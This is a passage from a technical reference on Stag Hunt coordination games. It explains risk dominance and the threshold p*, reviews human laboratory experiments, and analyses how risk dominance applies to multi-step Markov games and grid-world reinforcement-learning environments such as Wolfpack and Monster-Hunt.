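| 0.24 | 40 | 25 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.31 | 40 | 45 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.32 | 30 | 25 | 81% | 96% |
| 0.38 | 20 | 25 | 73% | 91% |
| 0.40 | 30 | 45 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.43 | 10 | 25 | 63% | 57% |
| 0.44 | 40 | 65 | 73% | 84% |
| 0.47 | 20 | 45 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.53 | 10 | 45 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.55 | 30 | 65 | 56% | 36% |
| 0.62 | 20 | 65 | 47% | 20% |
| 0.67 | 10 | 65 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 40 | 85 | 60% | 50% |
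| 0.86 | 30 | 85 | 51% | 21% |
| 0.89 | 20 | 85 | 39% | 11% |
| 0.91 | 10 | 85 | 40% | 9% |

By the last period, a majority had settled on the risk-dominant action in 14 of the 16 games. People mostly moved toward that action as they gained experience. Choosing stag became more common in six of the eight games where stag was risk-dominant, and less common in all eight where it was not.

Even so, behaviour did not switch abruptly at p* = 1/2, although hunting declined steeply around it. In the four games where a forager paired with a hunter got 45, the final share of hunters fell from 96% to 80%, 40% and 19% as the lone hunter's payoff was lowered from 40 to 10 in steps of 10. The largest drop was between p* = 0.40 and p* = 0.47, and stag was risk-dominant in both of those games. Dal Bó and colleagues also found that the decline flattened out, with p* having a large effect where stag was risk-dominant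 and little effect where it was not. For people, as for gradient learners with varied starting points, p* is better for predicting how likely stag is than for dividing games into two kinds.

Groups playing the same game also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the game with p* = 0.43, more than 90% of the subjects in one session came to hunt, but fewer than 20% did in another. The payoffs were identical, so the difference must have come from the people, their early choices or chance.

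In seven of the eight stag-favouring games in this experiment, a forager earned less beside a hunter (25 or 45) than beside another forager (60), which breaks the condition c ≥ m in Peysakhovich and Lerer's definition of a Stag Hunt. Only the game with p* = 0.44 both meets their definition and has stag as the risk-dominant equilibrium. It ended with 84% hunting.

The threshold p* assumes that people care only about average payoffs, but a subject who dislikes gambling would want better odds before hunting. To check whether this mattered, Dal Bó and colleagues repeated the experiment with 70 more students and made each point a percentage chance of winning a fixed prize, which removes the usual reason to be cautious about points. By the last period, behavior in none of the sixteen games differed significantly from the original experiment.

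The setting had a much larger effect. When new groups played only one of the games instead of sixteen at once, they hunted more, both at p* = 0.40 and at p* = 0.62. Foraging was risk-dominant in the second game, yet hunting became more common with experience and reached a high level. Giving subjects five actions and five equilibria did not reduce hunting, so the number of options is unlikely to be the explanation. Dal Bó and colleagues found some evidence that subjects hunted more when neighbouring games on the screen had a lower p*, but the effect was statistically clear only in the first period.

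### Same p*, different behaviour

Games with the same p* can produce different behaviour. In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) tested three games with p* = 0.8 and different incentives to choose the best reply. This incentive, which they called the optimisation premium, is the sum of the two deviation losses, (h − c) + (m − g), so it measures how much players lose by guessing wrong about their partner. With payoffs rescaled so that joint hunting yields 1 and lone hunting yields 0, the premiums were 0.33, 0.56 and 1.11. A larger premium made people more likely to choose the best reply and more responsive to what happened in earlier periods.

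The premium is also a factor in the policy-gradient slope given earlier, where it equals 2 − g for the 2/1/g matrix. A larger premium therefore makes a gradient learner respond more strongly to the partner's behaviour. Battalio and colleagues' finding about responsiveness fits this formula, even though people are not gradient learners.

It is harder to say whether the premium also changes how many people hunt, because other features of the payoffs changed with it across the three games. As the premium rose, the rescaled payoff for joint foraging rose from 27% to 89% of the payoff for joint hunting, and foraging became less variable relative to hunting. Dubois and colleagues separated some of these changes in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*. They compared the two actions' payoff ranges, meaning how much each action's payoff depends on the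 partner's choice. A larger premium had no effect on how often people chose each action when the ratio of these ranges was held fixed. But people foraged much more when foraging was made less variable relative to hunting and the premium stayed the same. Dubois and colleagues also confirmed that a larger premium made people more responsive to the history of play.

*Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) reports an even closer comparison, using two games from an experiment by Kendall. Both games have a p* of about 0.54 and a premium of 24 points. On the rescaled payoffs, joint foraging is worth 93% as much as joint hunting in the first game but only 15% as much in the second. Hunting fell from 64% to 50% over 75 rounds in the first game and rose from 81% to 88% in the second. Of the first game's four sessions, one ended with almost everyone foraging, one with everyone hunting, and two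 with a roughly even split.

The policy-gradient formula gives the same slope in both games, so policy-gradient learners with the same starting policies would have the same expected updates, however much better joint hunting was. People evidently noticed how much they stood to gain. This may have mattered mainly by affecting their first choices. In the first round 81% hunted, well above the 54% threshold, so hunting was already the better choice. In the other game 64% hunted, also above the threshold but by less, and not every group stayed above it.

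Silva proposes a measure that takes this gain into account. With payoffs rescaled in the same way, "relative salience" is

[e / (e + e^m)] / [e^m / (e^m + e^(1 − c))],

which is higher when joint foraging pays little and when leaving joint hunting costs a lot. Across ten experiments with 33 games and about 2,500 people, it predicted individual choices at the end of play, and p* added nothing significant once the analysis included it. That is a real challenge to p* as an account of human behaviour, but the test has limits. Silva selected games in which foraging was risk-dominant (a few are in fact ties), so the sample cannot show whether p* separates them from games where stag is risk-dominant. The new measure also uses the same payoffs that determine p*, which makes it difficult to separate the two statistically.

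In the same data, people usually reached the forage equilibrium after many of them had started by hunting. On average, 61% hunted in the first round and 37% in the last. In 77% of sessions, at least half the subjects hunted in the first round. In many of these games p* was 0.75 or more, so hunting was not worthwhile when only 61% of the group hunted. But in 18% of sessions, at least 80% of subjects were still hunting in the final round.

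## Calculating risk dominance when the stag is several steps away

The rules of a multi-step hunt specify what an agent receives for catching a stag or a hare, how the agents move and when the episode ends, but not the four payoffs that determine p*. To apply risk dominance, a researcher has to turn these rules into a two-by-two matrix. The simplest way is to copy the reward for each event into the matrix. Another is to calculate the value of each action in one state of the game, including later rewards. A third is to train agents, play them against one another and average what they earn. These methods can give different answers about which equilibrium is risk-dominant, even in a very simple hunt.

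### A stag that takes T steps to catch

Suppose two hunters can catch a stag by hunting together for T steps in a row, and each gets R when they do. A hunter who forages catches a hare worth r on every step. If either hunter forages before they have caught the stag, it escapes for good. (This example and the calculations based on it are this reference's own, not published results.)

A hunter who spends eight steps on the stag gives up eight hares, but copying the rewards into a matrix ignores this loss. If R = 10 and r = 1, the matrix gives 10 for joint hunting, 1 for foraging and 0 for hunting alone, so p* = 1/10 and hunting appears to be a very good bet however far away the stag is.

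A better matrix compares whole plans over the same T steps. It should also allow for discounting, since most reinforcement learners value later rewards less. With a discount factor d slightly below 1, a reward that arrives k steps from now counts for d^k of its face value. Rewards on the first step count in full, so catching the stag on step T is worth

h = R d^(T−1),

and foraging for all T steps is worth

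F = r(1 + d + … + d^(T−1)) = r(1 − d^T)/(1 − d).

After T steps the stag is gone, whether or not the hunters caught it. Only hares remain, so later rewards are the same for every plan and don't affect the comparison.

The payoff for hunting alone depends on how the lone hunter reacts. A hunter who persists for all T steps gets nothing. The loss from leaving the stag equilibrium is then h − F and the loss from leaving the forage equilibrium is F, so

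p* = F / [(h − F) + F] = F/h.

But a hunter who sees after one step that the partner is foraging could forage from the second step on. This hunter misses only one hare, so the loss from leaving the forage equilibrium is r, and

p* = r / [(h − F) + r].

With R = 10, r = 1 and d = 0.95, the two formulas give the following values.

| Steps to the stag (T) | Both hunt (h) | Both forage (F) | p* if a lone hunter persists | p* if a lone hunter switches after one step |
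|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 9.50 | 1.95 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 9.03 | 2.85 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 8.57 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 8.15 | 4.52 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 7.74 | 5.30 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 7.35 | 6.03 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 6.98 | 6.73 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Joint hunting is payoff-dominant when the stag is up to eight steps away. At nine steps, foraging is worth more than catching the stag (7.40 against 6.63), so the game is no longer a Stag Hunt.

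The risk-dominant equilibrium changes from stag to forage between T = 4 and T = 5 if lone hunters persist, and between T = 7 and T = 8 if they switch after one step. When the stag is five, six or seven steps away, the risk-dominant equilibrium therefore depends on what a hunter does when the other player doesn't join the hunt, a situation that doesn't arise at either equilibrium.

The discount factor matters less than this. The first change still comes between four and five steps at both d = 0.99 and d = 0.9. The second moves to between eight and nine steps at d = 0.99 and is between six and seven at d = 0.9.

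The crossing points also change little if a new stag appears as soon as the hunters catch the last one. Suppose each player hunts or forages permanently, except that a lone hunter may give up on a partner who forages. Joint hunting and joint foraging are then both worth 1/(1 − d^T) times as much as before. If lone hunters persist, this factor cancels and p* does not change. If they switch, p* falls because a hunter now gives up one hare for a chance at many stags. It drops from 0.43 to 0.19 at seven steps and from 0.80 to 0.57 at eight, so p* still crosses 0.5 between seven and eight steps.

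Real agents may take longer than one step to react. A lone hunter that takes k steps to give up loses the first k hares, and stag is risk-dominant when those hares are worth less than h − F. In the six-step hunt, h − F is 2.44, two hares are worth 1.95, and three are worth 2.85. Stag is therefore risk-dominant if a lone hunter gives up within two steps, and forage is risk-dominant if it takes longer.

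### When both hunters can turn back

The freedom to switch is a pure advantage for hunting when a hunter faces a fixed partner, but when both hunters can switch, each also has to worry that the other will. Kováč and Steiner (2013), in *Reversibility in Dynamic Coordination Problems*, analysed this trade-off in a model where many small investors decide whether to join a project with two production stages. The investors start with slightly inaccurate private information about the project's prospects and learn more between the stages. Kováč and Steiner compared a version in which investors can leave after the first stage with one in which the first decision is final.

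An option to leave can make coordination easier or harder, depending on how participation in one stage affects payoffs in the other. If late profits depend partly on how many people took part early, the option helps, because people who join and then leave have still contributed to those profits. If early profits depend partly on how many people stay, the option hurts, because each departure lowers early profits for everyone who took part. If neither stage's profits depend on participation in the other, the option makes no difference. An option to delay joining has the opposite effects.

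These results concern crowds of small investors, so they don't carry over directly to two hunters. But the possibility that a partner leaves partway also matters in the six-step hunt, because a hunter loses more to a partner who leaves late than to one who never joins. The p* of 0.29 assumes that an unreliable partner forages from the start. If such a partner instead hunts for three steps and then leaves, and the hunter reacts one step later, the hunter loses four hares, worth 3.71, and p* rises to 0.60.

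Waiting can have the opposite effect if it reveals what the partner intends. Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2023), in *Coordination via delay*, start from a game in which two players get 4 each if both take the risky action, a player who takes it alone gets 0, and the safe action always gives x, with x between 2 and 4. In the one-shot game p* is x/4, so the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant. They then add an earlier period in which each player can irrevocably take the safe action or wait. A player who waits sees whether the other has taken the safe action before making a final choice.

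A player can now wait, take the risk if the partner also waited, and play safe if the partner did not. This plan earns 4 against itself and x against a partner who plays safe at once. In a two-by-two matrix of this plan and immediate safe play, p* falls from x/4 to 0, because a player loses nothing by waiting when the partner plays safe. Joint safe play is then only a weak equilibrium, since a player who waits instead is no worse off. In the multi-step hunt, however, a hunter who waits to see the partner's first step gives up a hare. The switching formula for p* includes this loss, and p* goes to zero as the hare becomes worthless.

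Jin and colleagues also give a reason for both players to wait and then take the risk. A player who plans to play safe regardless loses nothing by doing so immediately, and this warns a partner who would otherwise take the risk alone. If players care even slightly about not hurting each other for no benefit, waiting therefore signals an intention to take the risk. In their experiments with groups of four, adding the option to wait significantly increased the number of efficient outcomes, and most subjects followed this plan. A simple policy-gradient learner doesn't reason about a partner's intentions, but it can learn by trial and error that waiting for a partner and then responding earns a high reward.

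### Continuation values at each state

So far each row of the matrix has been a plan for the whole hunt. Another approach is to build a separate matrix, called a stage game, for each state of the Markov game. Each payoff is the immediate reward for a joint action plus the discounted value of what follows (the continuation value).

In the example, suppose both players have hunted so far and need n more steps. If both keep hunting to the end, each gets the value of an n-step hunt. If both forage now, the stag escapes and they forage for the remaining steps. A player who hunts while the other forages gets nothing on this step and forages afterwards, losing one hare. These are the payoffs of a hunter who switches after one step, so the last column of the table also gives p* at each point of a longer hunt.

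That column, read from bottom to top, shows how the risk changes as the hunters advance. A seven-step hunt starts with a p* of 0.43, which falls to 0.17 after three joint steps because the stag is closer and the hares already given up no longer affect the decision. An eight-step hunt starts at 0.80, so forage is risk-dominant. After one joint step, p* falls to 0.43 and stag is risk-dominant from then on, so two hunters who got past the first step by accident would have good reason to continue.

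To fill in a stage game, we have to assume how play continues. The values above assume that two players who hunt together now will keep hunting. If they would instead forage on the next step, hunting now would be pointless. In a game with a fixed last step, we can solve that step first, use its value to solve the step before, and so on. Many Markov games have no fixed last step, and each of their equilibria gives its own set of stage games.

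Game theorists have tried to extend Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, their general definition of risk dominance, to such games. Herings and Peeters (2000), in *Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, call the extension "neither straightforward nor unique". They consider stationary strategies, which assign fixed probabilities to the actions in each state regardless of how the players got there. Mixing actions in this way differs from mixing plans. With a willing partner, a hunter who tosses a coin once to pick a plan completes a four-step hunt half the time, while one who tosses a coin at every step completes it one time in sixteen. A belief that gives equal weight to hunting and foraging can therefore imply very different chances that a partner will complete the hunt, depending on whether the weights apply to plans or to actions.

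Their version of the procedure leads from any prior belief about the players' strategies to a single stationary equilibrium in almost every such game. The researcher has to supply the prior. *Equilibrium Selection in Stochastic Games* (Herings and Peeters, 2003) later compared several possible definitions and showed that exactly one both agrees with Harsanyi and Selten's formulation for ordinary games and respects stationarity. Markov games therefore have a principled definition of equilibrium selection, but it is much more complicated than comparing two products of deviation losses.

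Risk dominance is also harder to calculate in a grid world because the actions are movements such as "step left", and a single movement may bring an agent closer to both a stag and a hare. With five actions per player, the stage game at each state is a five-by-five matrix with no row for "hunt" or "forage".

### Building a matrix from trained policies

The third approach avoids this difficulty by treating "hunt" and "forage" as labels for whole policies and measuring what those policies earn. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues used it on two grid-world games of their own design in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), and called the result an empirical payoff matrix.

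One of the games, Wolfpack, resembles a Stag Hunt. Two wolves chase a moving prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are close enough. The agents were independent learners that used deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. To build the matrix, Leibo and colleagues proceeded as follows:

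- They trained agents under different conditions. A large capture radius and a high bonus for hunting together produced cooperative wolves, and a small radius and a low bonus produced lone wolves.
- They treated the first set of policies as cooperators and the second as defectors. Their general definition sorts policies by a measure of behaviour, with one cutoff for cooperation and another for defection, so a policy that falls in between belongs to neither set.
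- They drew policies from the two sets and matched them in every combination: two cooperators, one of each, and two defectors.
- They recorded the rewards from each episode and repeated the matches until the average in each cell settled down.

The four averages take the places of h, g, c and m. In Wolfpack, they formed a Stag Hunt under some settings and a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken under others. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets a higher reward by defecting whatever the partner does. In Chicken, a player does better by defecting if the partner cooperates and by cooperating if the partner defects. So a grid world may not be a Stag Hunt even if its story involves hunting together.

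Leibo and colleagues classified these matrices by two differences, which they called fear and greed. Fear is the gain from defecting when the partner defects, m − g. Greed is the gain from defecting when the partner cooperates, c − h. A Stag Hunt has positive fear and negative greed. These differences are the deviation losses under other names, except that greed has the opposite sign, so

p* = fear / (fear − greed).

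Anyone who has measured fear and greed can therefore calculate p* with no further experiments. The classification into three types of game does not show which equilibrium is risk-dominant. In the matrix that Leibo and colleagues give as the standard Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt and 1 if both forage. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the forager gets 3. A player who deviates alone from either equilibrium loses 1, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

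An empirical matrix is a much better basis for p* than a list of event rewards because it includes travel time, failed hunts and anything else that affects rewards in practice. But its payoffs depend on which policies are used. The payoff for hunting alone comes from pairing a trained cooperator with a defector, and a cooperator that trained only with reliable partners may never have learned to give up a hunt. In the six-step hunt, cooperators that never give up would produce a p* of 0.68, which makes forage risk-dominant. The stage game at the start of the same hunt gives 0.29 and the event rewards give 0.10, both of which make stag risk-dominant.

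Discounting can introduce a further discrepancy. Leibo and colleagues define the payoffs as discounted returns, which their agents learn to maximise. A matrix of undiscounted episode totals would overstate the value of distant rewards to the agents. For the five-step hunt with persistent hunters, p* is 1/2 with undiscounted totals and 0.56 with a discount factor of 0.95.

### What a two-policy matrix leaves out

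*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) counts a reduction from one model to another as exact only if it preserves the value of every combination of strategies, and with it the set of solutions. A two-policy matrix generally fails this test. Even if no player gains by switching between the two policies, a player may gain by switching to a third, so an equilibrium of the matrix is not necessarily an equilibrium of the full game.

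The reduction also leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. In Leibo and colleagues' other game, Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. Most of the social dilemmas they found in this game were Prisoner's Dilemmas, which also occur in Wolfpack, yet larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to task difficulty, since aiming a beam at a rival is harder than collecting apples in peace, whereas hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone. No change to the four payoffs captures this difference. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, also found that versions of a grid-world hunt that map to the same matrix game can lead learners to very different strategies.

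Cooperation can also take several forms. Some wolves learned to find each other first and then chase the prey together. Others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. A pair with one wolf of each type may cooperate less well than two wolves with the same habit, but a matrix with a single cooperative row averages over these pairings. Low earnings for joint hunting could then reflect mismatched hunting methods, even when both agents are trying to cooperate.

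The calculation's most serious omission for predicting where learning ends is probably the agents' initial behavior. The threshold of p* = 1/2 assumes a partner who hunts half the time, but an untrained agent in a multi-step game chooses at random, independently, on each step. A partner who hunts with probability 1/2 on each step of the four-step hunt has a 1/16 chance of completing it. Against that partner, persistent hunting earns an average of 8.57/16 = 0.54 and foraging earns 3.71, so foraging is the better reply even though stag is risk-dominant in the two-plan matrix.

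Against this random partner, persistent hunting earns more than foraging only when the stag is one or two steps away, and being able to switch after the partner's first lapse does not extend that range. A hunter who can switch earns 2.85 on average in the two-step hunt, where foraging yields 1.95, but only 2.28 in the three-step hunt, where foraging yields 2.85. Stag is risk-dominant up to four steps away in the matrix for persistent hunters and up to seven in the matrix for hunters who switch. So when the stag is three or more steps away, learners that start with random actions should drift towards foraging even where stag is risk-dominant.

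The exact distances depend on the rule that a single lapse loses the stag. Random agents will catch the stag more often if it stays nearby while a careless partner catches up, and more often still if it walks towards them. The per-step calculation shows only that p* for whole plans and the success rate of untrained agents are separate quantities, and predicting learning requires both.

Leibo and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with the distance formula. A higher discount factor makes a distant stag more valuable, so p* falls and we would expect more cooperation. In Wolfpack, however, agents with higher discount factors hunted alone more often. The two situations are not equivalent, because the formula describes a choice between immediate hares and a later stag, whereas both strategies in Wolfpack pursue the same prey. But waiting for a partner takes time in Wolfpack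 too, so we might still have expected a higher discount factor to increase cooperation.

### Noisy selection in Markov games

Using continuation values, we can extend the results on noisy learning to multi-step games. Zhang and colleagues proved that selection rules for matrix games carry over to Markov games if agents apply them to continuation values. Each agent keeps a separate copy of the learning rule for each state at each stage, and uses that copy to choose its action there. The payoff in the learning rule is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of what follows.

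The result is easiest to understand by working backward from the last stage. Each state there is an ordinary matrix game because nothing follows it, so the rule selects the same equilibrium as it would in a one-shot game. As play at the last stage settles, so do the values of its states. The stage before it then becomes a matrix game with nearly fixed payoffs, and the rule selects an equilibrium there too. The process continues back to the first stage. Agents must keep making occasional mistakes throughout, so that they keep visiting states they would otherwise avoid and can learn the values of those states.

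The equilibrium selected depends on the agents' learning rule. Some rules favour a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, where no player can do better without another doing worse. Log-linear learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric two-action stage game, as it does in one-shot games. In a multi-step game, the theorem therefore applies risk dominance to the stage game at each state, not to a single matrix for the whole game.

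Zhang and colleagues illustrate their framework with a two-stage hunt. The stag is worth 3.75 to each hunter, and a hare is worth 2 to a hunter who takes it alone or 1 to each if both go for it. The rules most naturally mean that both players must choose the stag at both stages to catch it, that a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, and that only hares remain if the first stage fails.

If both agents hunted at the first stage, then at the second stage joint hunting gives each a payoff of 3.75, hunting alone gives 0, and foraging gives 2 if the other agent hunts or 1 if it forages. The deviation losses are 1.75 from joint hunting and 1 from joint foraging, so p* is 1/2.75, or about 0.36, and stag is risk-dominant.

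The first-stage payoffs include what the players earn later. If both players hunt, they get nothing immediately but go on to catch the stag. Any other combination leads to a second stage in which both forage and earn 1 each.

| First stage | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 0 + 3.75 = 3.75 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| **Forage** | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The deviation losses are now 0.75 and 1, so p* is about 0.57. Forage is risk-dominant at the first stage, although stag is risk-dominant at the second and joint hunting pays almost twice as much as joint foraging. Log-linear learners should therefore end up foraging at the first stage and rarely begin a hunt, though they would finish any hunt they began. The stages conflict in this way for any stag worth between 3 and 4. Above 4, stag is risk-dominant at both stages.

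Copying the event rewards into one matrix would give only the second-stage value of 0.36 and the wrong prediction. A matrix of whole policies could also be wrong, depending on which policy is labelled "hunt". Even this small game has eight deterministic policies, since a policy specifies one action for the first stage, one for a second stage with the stag still available and one for a second stage without it. Suppose the "hunt" policy goes for the stag at both stages, even after the partner has let it escape. A player who forages twice beside this hunter gets 2 + 2 = 4, which is more than the 3.75 from hunting together. Since two foragers get 2 each and a hunter paired with a forager gets 0, the matrix is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the "hunt" policy instead switches to hares after a failed first stage, the matrix is the Stag Hunt in the table above.

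Zhang and colleagues ran two simulations of their game, each with 100 runs of 10,000 iterations. The formulas for log-linear learning give estimates of how the pair would behave over that time if the second-stage values were settled and one player revised its first-stage action in each iteration. When β, the parameter that makes mistakes that lose more payoff rarer, is 10, the pair forages about 92% of the time in the long run. A pair that starts by hunting takes about 3,600 revisions on average to reach joint foraging, so 10,000 iterations are usually enough. At β = 16, the long-run share of foraging rises to 98%, but the same move takes about 326,000 revisions on average, so a pair that started by hunting would almost certainly still be hunting at the end of a run.

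The theorem's guarantees are asymptotic, so they don't bound this waiting time. They also require the learning rule's assumptions to hold at every stage and in every state. For log-linear learning, every stage game must have a potential. Symmetric two-action games always have one, but a stage game in a grid world may have no exact potential if one hunter is next to a hare and the other is several steps from one.

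The theorem also assumes that agents observe one another's actions, because the value of hunting at a state depends on what the partner does there. Independent learners usually lack this information or do not use it when they estimate values. An independent PPO agent learns from its own rewards, averaged over whatever its partner did, so the theorem does not cover it, even if stag is risk-dominant at every state.

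## Grid-world experiments that vary the penalty for hunting alone

In a matrix Stag Hunt, lowering the payoff for hunting alone raises p* and makes joint hunting rarer. To test whether this also happens in longer games, Peysakhovich and Lerer built three grid worlds and a version of the Atari game Pong, and varied the risk of relying on a partner. Tang and colleagues later adapted two of the grid worlds, and other researchers have reused them. Cooperation becomes rarer in these games as the risk rises, but risk dominance is often not the best explanation.

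### Markov Stag Hunt

Two agents share a 5-by-5 grid with one stag and two plants, and on each step an agent moves one square up, down, left or right. An agent that moves onto a plant gets 1 point. If both agents move onto the stag together, each gets 5 points, but an agent that moves onto it alone loses points. A plant reappears elsewhere after an agent picks it, and the stag reappears elsewhere after the agents catch it together. The stag always moves towards the nearest agent, though it can't catch one that keeps moving away.

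Call the penalty for meeting the stag alone z. Copying the event rewards into a matrix gives 5 for joint hunting, 1 for foraging and −z for hunting alone. The deviation losses are 4 and 1 + z, so

p* = (1 + z)/(5 + z).

This is 0.2 with no penalty, 0.5 at z = 3 and 0.73 at z = 10. By this calculation, stag is risk-dominant for penalties below 3 and forage for penalties above 3.

Selfish agents coordinated less as the penalty rose. The agents learned from an image of the board using REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, for 200,000 episodes. Peysakhovich and Lerer report that each pair came to either always hunt or always play safe. However, they plot average payoffs instead of the share of pairs that hunted, and they don't identify a penalty at which most pairs stopped hunting. Their results support the prediction that coordination falls as the penalty rises, but not that pairs switch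 at a penalty of 3.

There is little reason to expect the switch at exactly 3, because agents are rewarded per event, regardless of how long the event takes. Suppose a forager collects ρ plants in the time a pair takes to catch one stag, and a lone hunter meets the stag as often as a pair does. Foraging then earns ρ points for every 5 from joint hunting, and the risk-dominant equilibrium changes at z = 5 − 2ρ. This threshold is 4 if ρ is 1/2, 3 if ρ is 1, and 1 if ρ is 2.

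The switching point also depends on whether lone hunters give up. Suppose ρ = 1 and a pair could catch 20 stags in an episode. A hunter who left the stag equilibrium would lose 80 points, while a hunter who left the forage equilibrium, met the stag alone once and then foraged would lose only 1 + z. Stag would then be risk-dominant at any penalty below 79.

### Harvest

In Harvest, plants appear at random on the grid, with up to four present at a time. Each starts young, matures and eventually dies. An agent that picks a young plant gets 1 point, while picking a mature one gives 2 points to both agents. An agent that waits risks its partner picking the plant while it is still young.

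For a single plant, if both agents wait, each gets 2. If only one grabs the plant, that agent gets 1 and the other gets nothing. If both try to grab it, each gets 1/2 on average. An agent that deviates alone loses 1 when both would otherwise wait and 1/2 when both would otherwise grab, so p* is 1/3 and waiting is risk-dominant.

The length of the young stage doesn't enter this calculation, but it affects how often a plant survives to maturity. If a partner grabs a plant with probability 5% on each step, the plant survives 5 steps 77% of the time and 15 steps 46% of the time. Peysakhovich and Lerer kept the average lifespan at 20 steps, so a longer young stage meant a shorter mature one. They argue that changing the stage lengths in this way leaves the payoffs at both equilibria unchanged but alters what agents earn while they still behave randomly, since random agents pick up both young and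 mature plants. Agents coordinated less when the risk was higher, even though the single-plant p* stayed at 1/3.

### Escalation and Escalation Pong

In Escalation, one square of the grid is lit. If the agents step on it together, each gets 1 point and a neighbouring square lights up. They can continue the streak by stepping onto that square together. If one agent breaks the streak, the other loses points equal to a multiple of the streak's length. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version, breaking the streak also ends the game.

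Tang and colleagues set the penalty at 0.9L, where L is the number of joint steps so far. Considering only the next step, continuing together pays 1, continuing alone pays −0.9L and leaving pays 0. The critical belief is therefore

p* = 0.9L/(1 + 0.9L).

A pair that expects to continue until the end of a 50-step episode has more to gain from the next step. The last column below includes those future rewards, discounted at 0.99 per step, and assumes that neither agent earns anything more after the streak ends. (Tang and colleagues' main text has the light reappear elsewhere after one agent breaks the streak, whereas their appendix has the game end.)

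| Joint steps so far (L) | Penalty if the partner leaves | p* for the next step alone | p* if both would continue to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 27 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

Leaving becomes risk-dominant at L = 2 if agents consider only the next step, and at L = 25 if they expect to continue to the end. Either way, p* rises with the streak, so there is no single p* for the whole game.

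Peysakhovich and Lerer found that payoffs in Escalation changed smoothly with the size of the penalty, unlike in Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest. One reason is that Escalation has an equilibrium for each streak length at which both agents stop together, and longer streaks give higher payoffs but carry more risk. A larger penalty can therefore shorten a streak without eliminating cooperation. For example, an agent that considers only the next step and is 95% sure its partner will continue would itself continue at streaks of up to 38 if the penalty were 0.5 times the streak length, 21 if it were 0.9 times and 9 if it were twice the length. In Markov Stag Hunt, the main choice is between hunting and avoiding the stag, so pairs are more likely to switch abruptly from one to the other.

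Escalation Pong has the same structure. Each time a player hits the ball, both players get 1 point. If a player misses, the game ends and the other player loses points in proportion to the number of hits so far. Here too, payoffs varied smoothly with the penalty, although the agents had to learn from the screen image and needed some skill to hit the ball.

### Monster-Hunt

Tang and colleagues adapted Markov Stag Hunt into Monster-Hunt, replacing the stag with a monster and the plants with apples. Each agent gets 5 points for a joint catch and 2 for an apple, and an agent that meets the monster alone loses 2. The monster reappears elsewhere after any meeting. Under these event rewards, an agent loses 3 points by deviating alone from joint hunting and 4 by deviating alone from joint foraging, so p* is 4/7 and foraging is slightly risk-dominant.

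Ordinary policy gradient (PPO, with three random seeds) failed to find the highest-reward equilibrium, in which the agents meet and then chase the monster together. The same networks could learn this equilibrium, since Tang and colleagues found it by first training agents on altered rewards.

*Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) reports that agents trained with ordinary PPO learned only to eat apples in all 20 restarts of the same game. A p* of 4/7 can't account for this by itself. If agents in the matrix game started with hunting probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, 37% of pairs would learn to hunt the stag, and the chance of 20 failures in a row would be about 1 in 10,000.

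Untrained agents in Monster-Hunt start in a much worse position, because two agents moving at random over 25 squares are on the same square only about 4% of the time. With a reward of 5 for catching the monster together and a penalty of 2 for meeting it alone, the expected reward when the monster reaches one of them is about 0.04 × 5 − 0.96 × 2 = −1.7 points. With the same joint reward, the expected reward would be negative at any penalty above about 0.2. The agents learn to avoid the monster long before they could learn to hunt together.

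The monster's pursuit doesn't solve this problem. It chases the nearest agent, so the other agent has to wander onto the same square at the right moment, as Peysakhovich and Lerer note about their own chasing stag.

Foraging may not be risk-dominant once agents know how to hunt. Tang and colleagues also trained an agent to adapt to different partners, and its results give a rough estimate of the payoffs over a 50-step episode. With a cooperative partner, it averaged 20.9 joint catches and a few apples, worth about 110 points. With a partner that ate apples, it earned about 36, mostly from apples. If foraging is worth 36 with either kind of partner, an agent that stops hunting while its partner continues loses 74. Foraging is then risk-dominant only if a lone hunter would meet the monster more than 19 times, about as often as a skilled pair catches it. If lone hunters gave up sooner, hunting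 would be risk-dominant.

Foraging is more clearly risk-dominant in the version used in *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu and Fang, 2023), where an agent that meets the monster alone loses 10 points. The event rewards give a p* of 0.8. One trained hunter averaged 20.6 points over a 20-step episode with another hunter and −15.0 with a partner that would not cooperate. On those figures, foraging is risk-dominant if it earns more than 2.8 points per episode, which takes only two apples. Most of the standard algorithms tested, including versions of PPO and independent policy gradient, learned to eat apples all or nearly all of the time.

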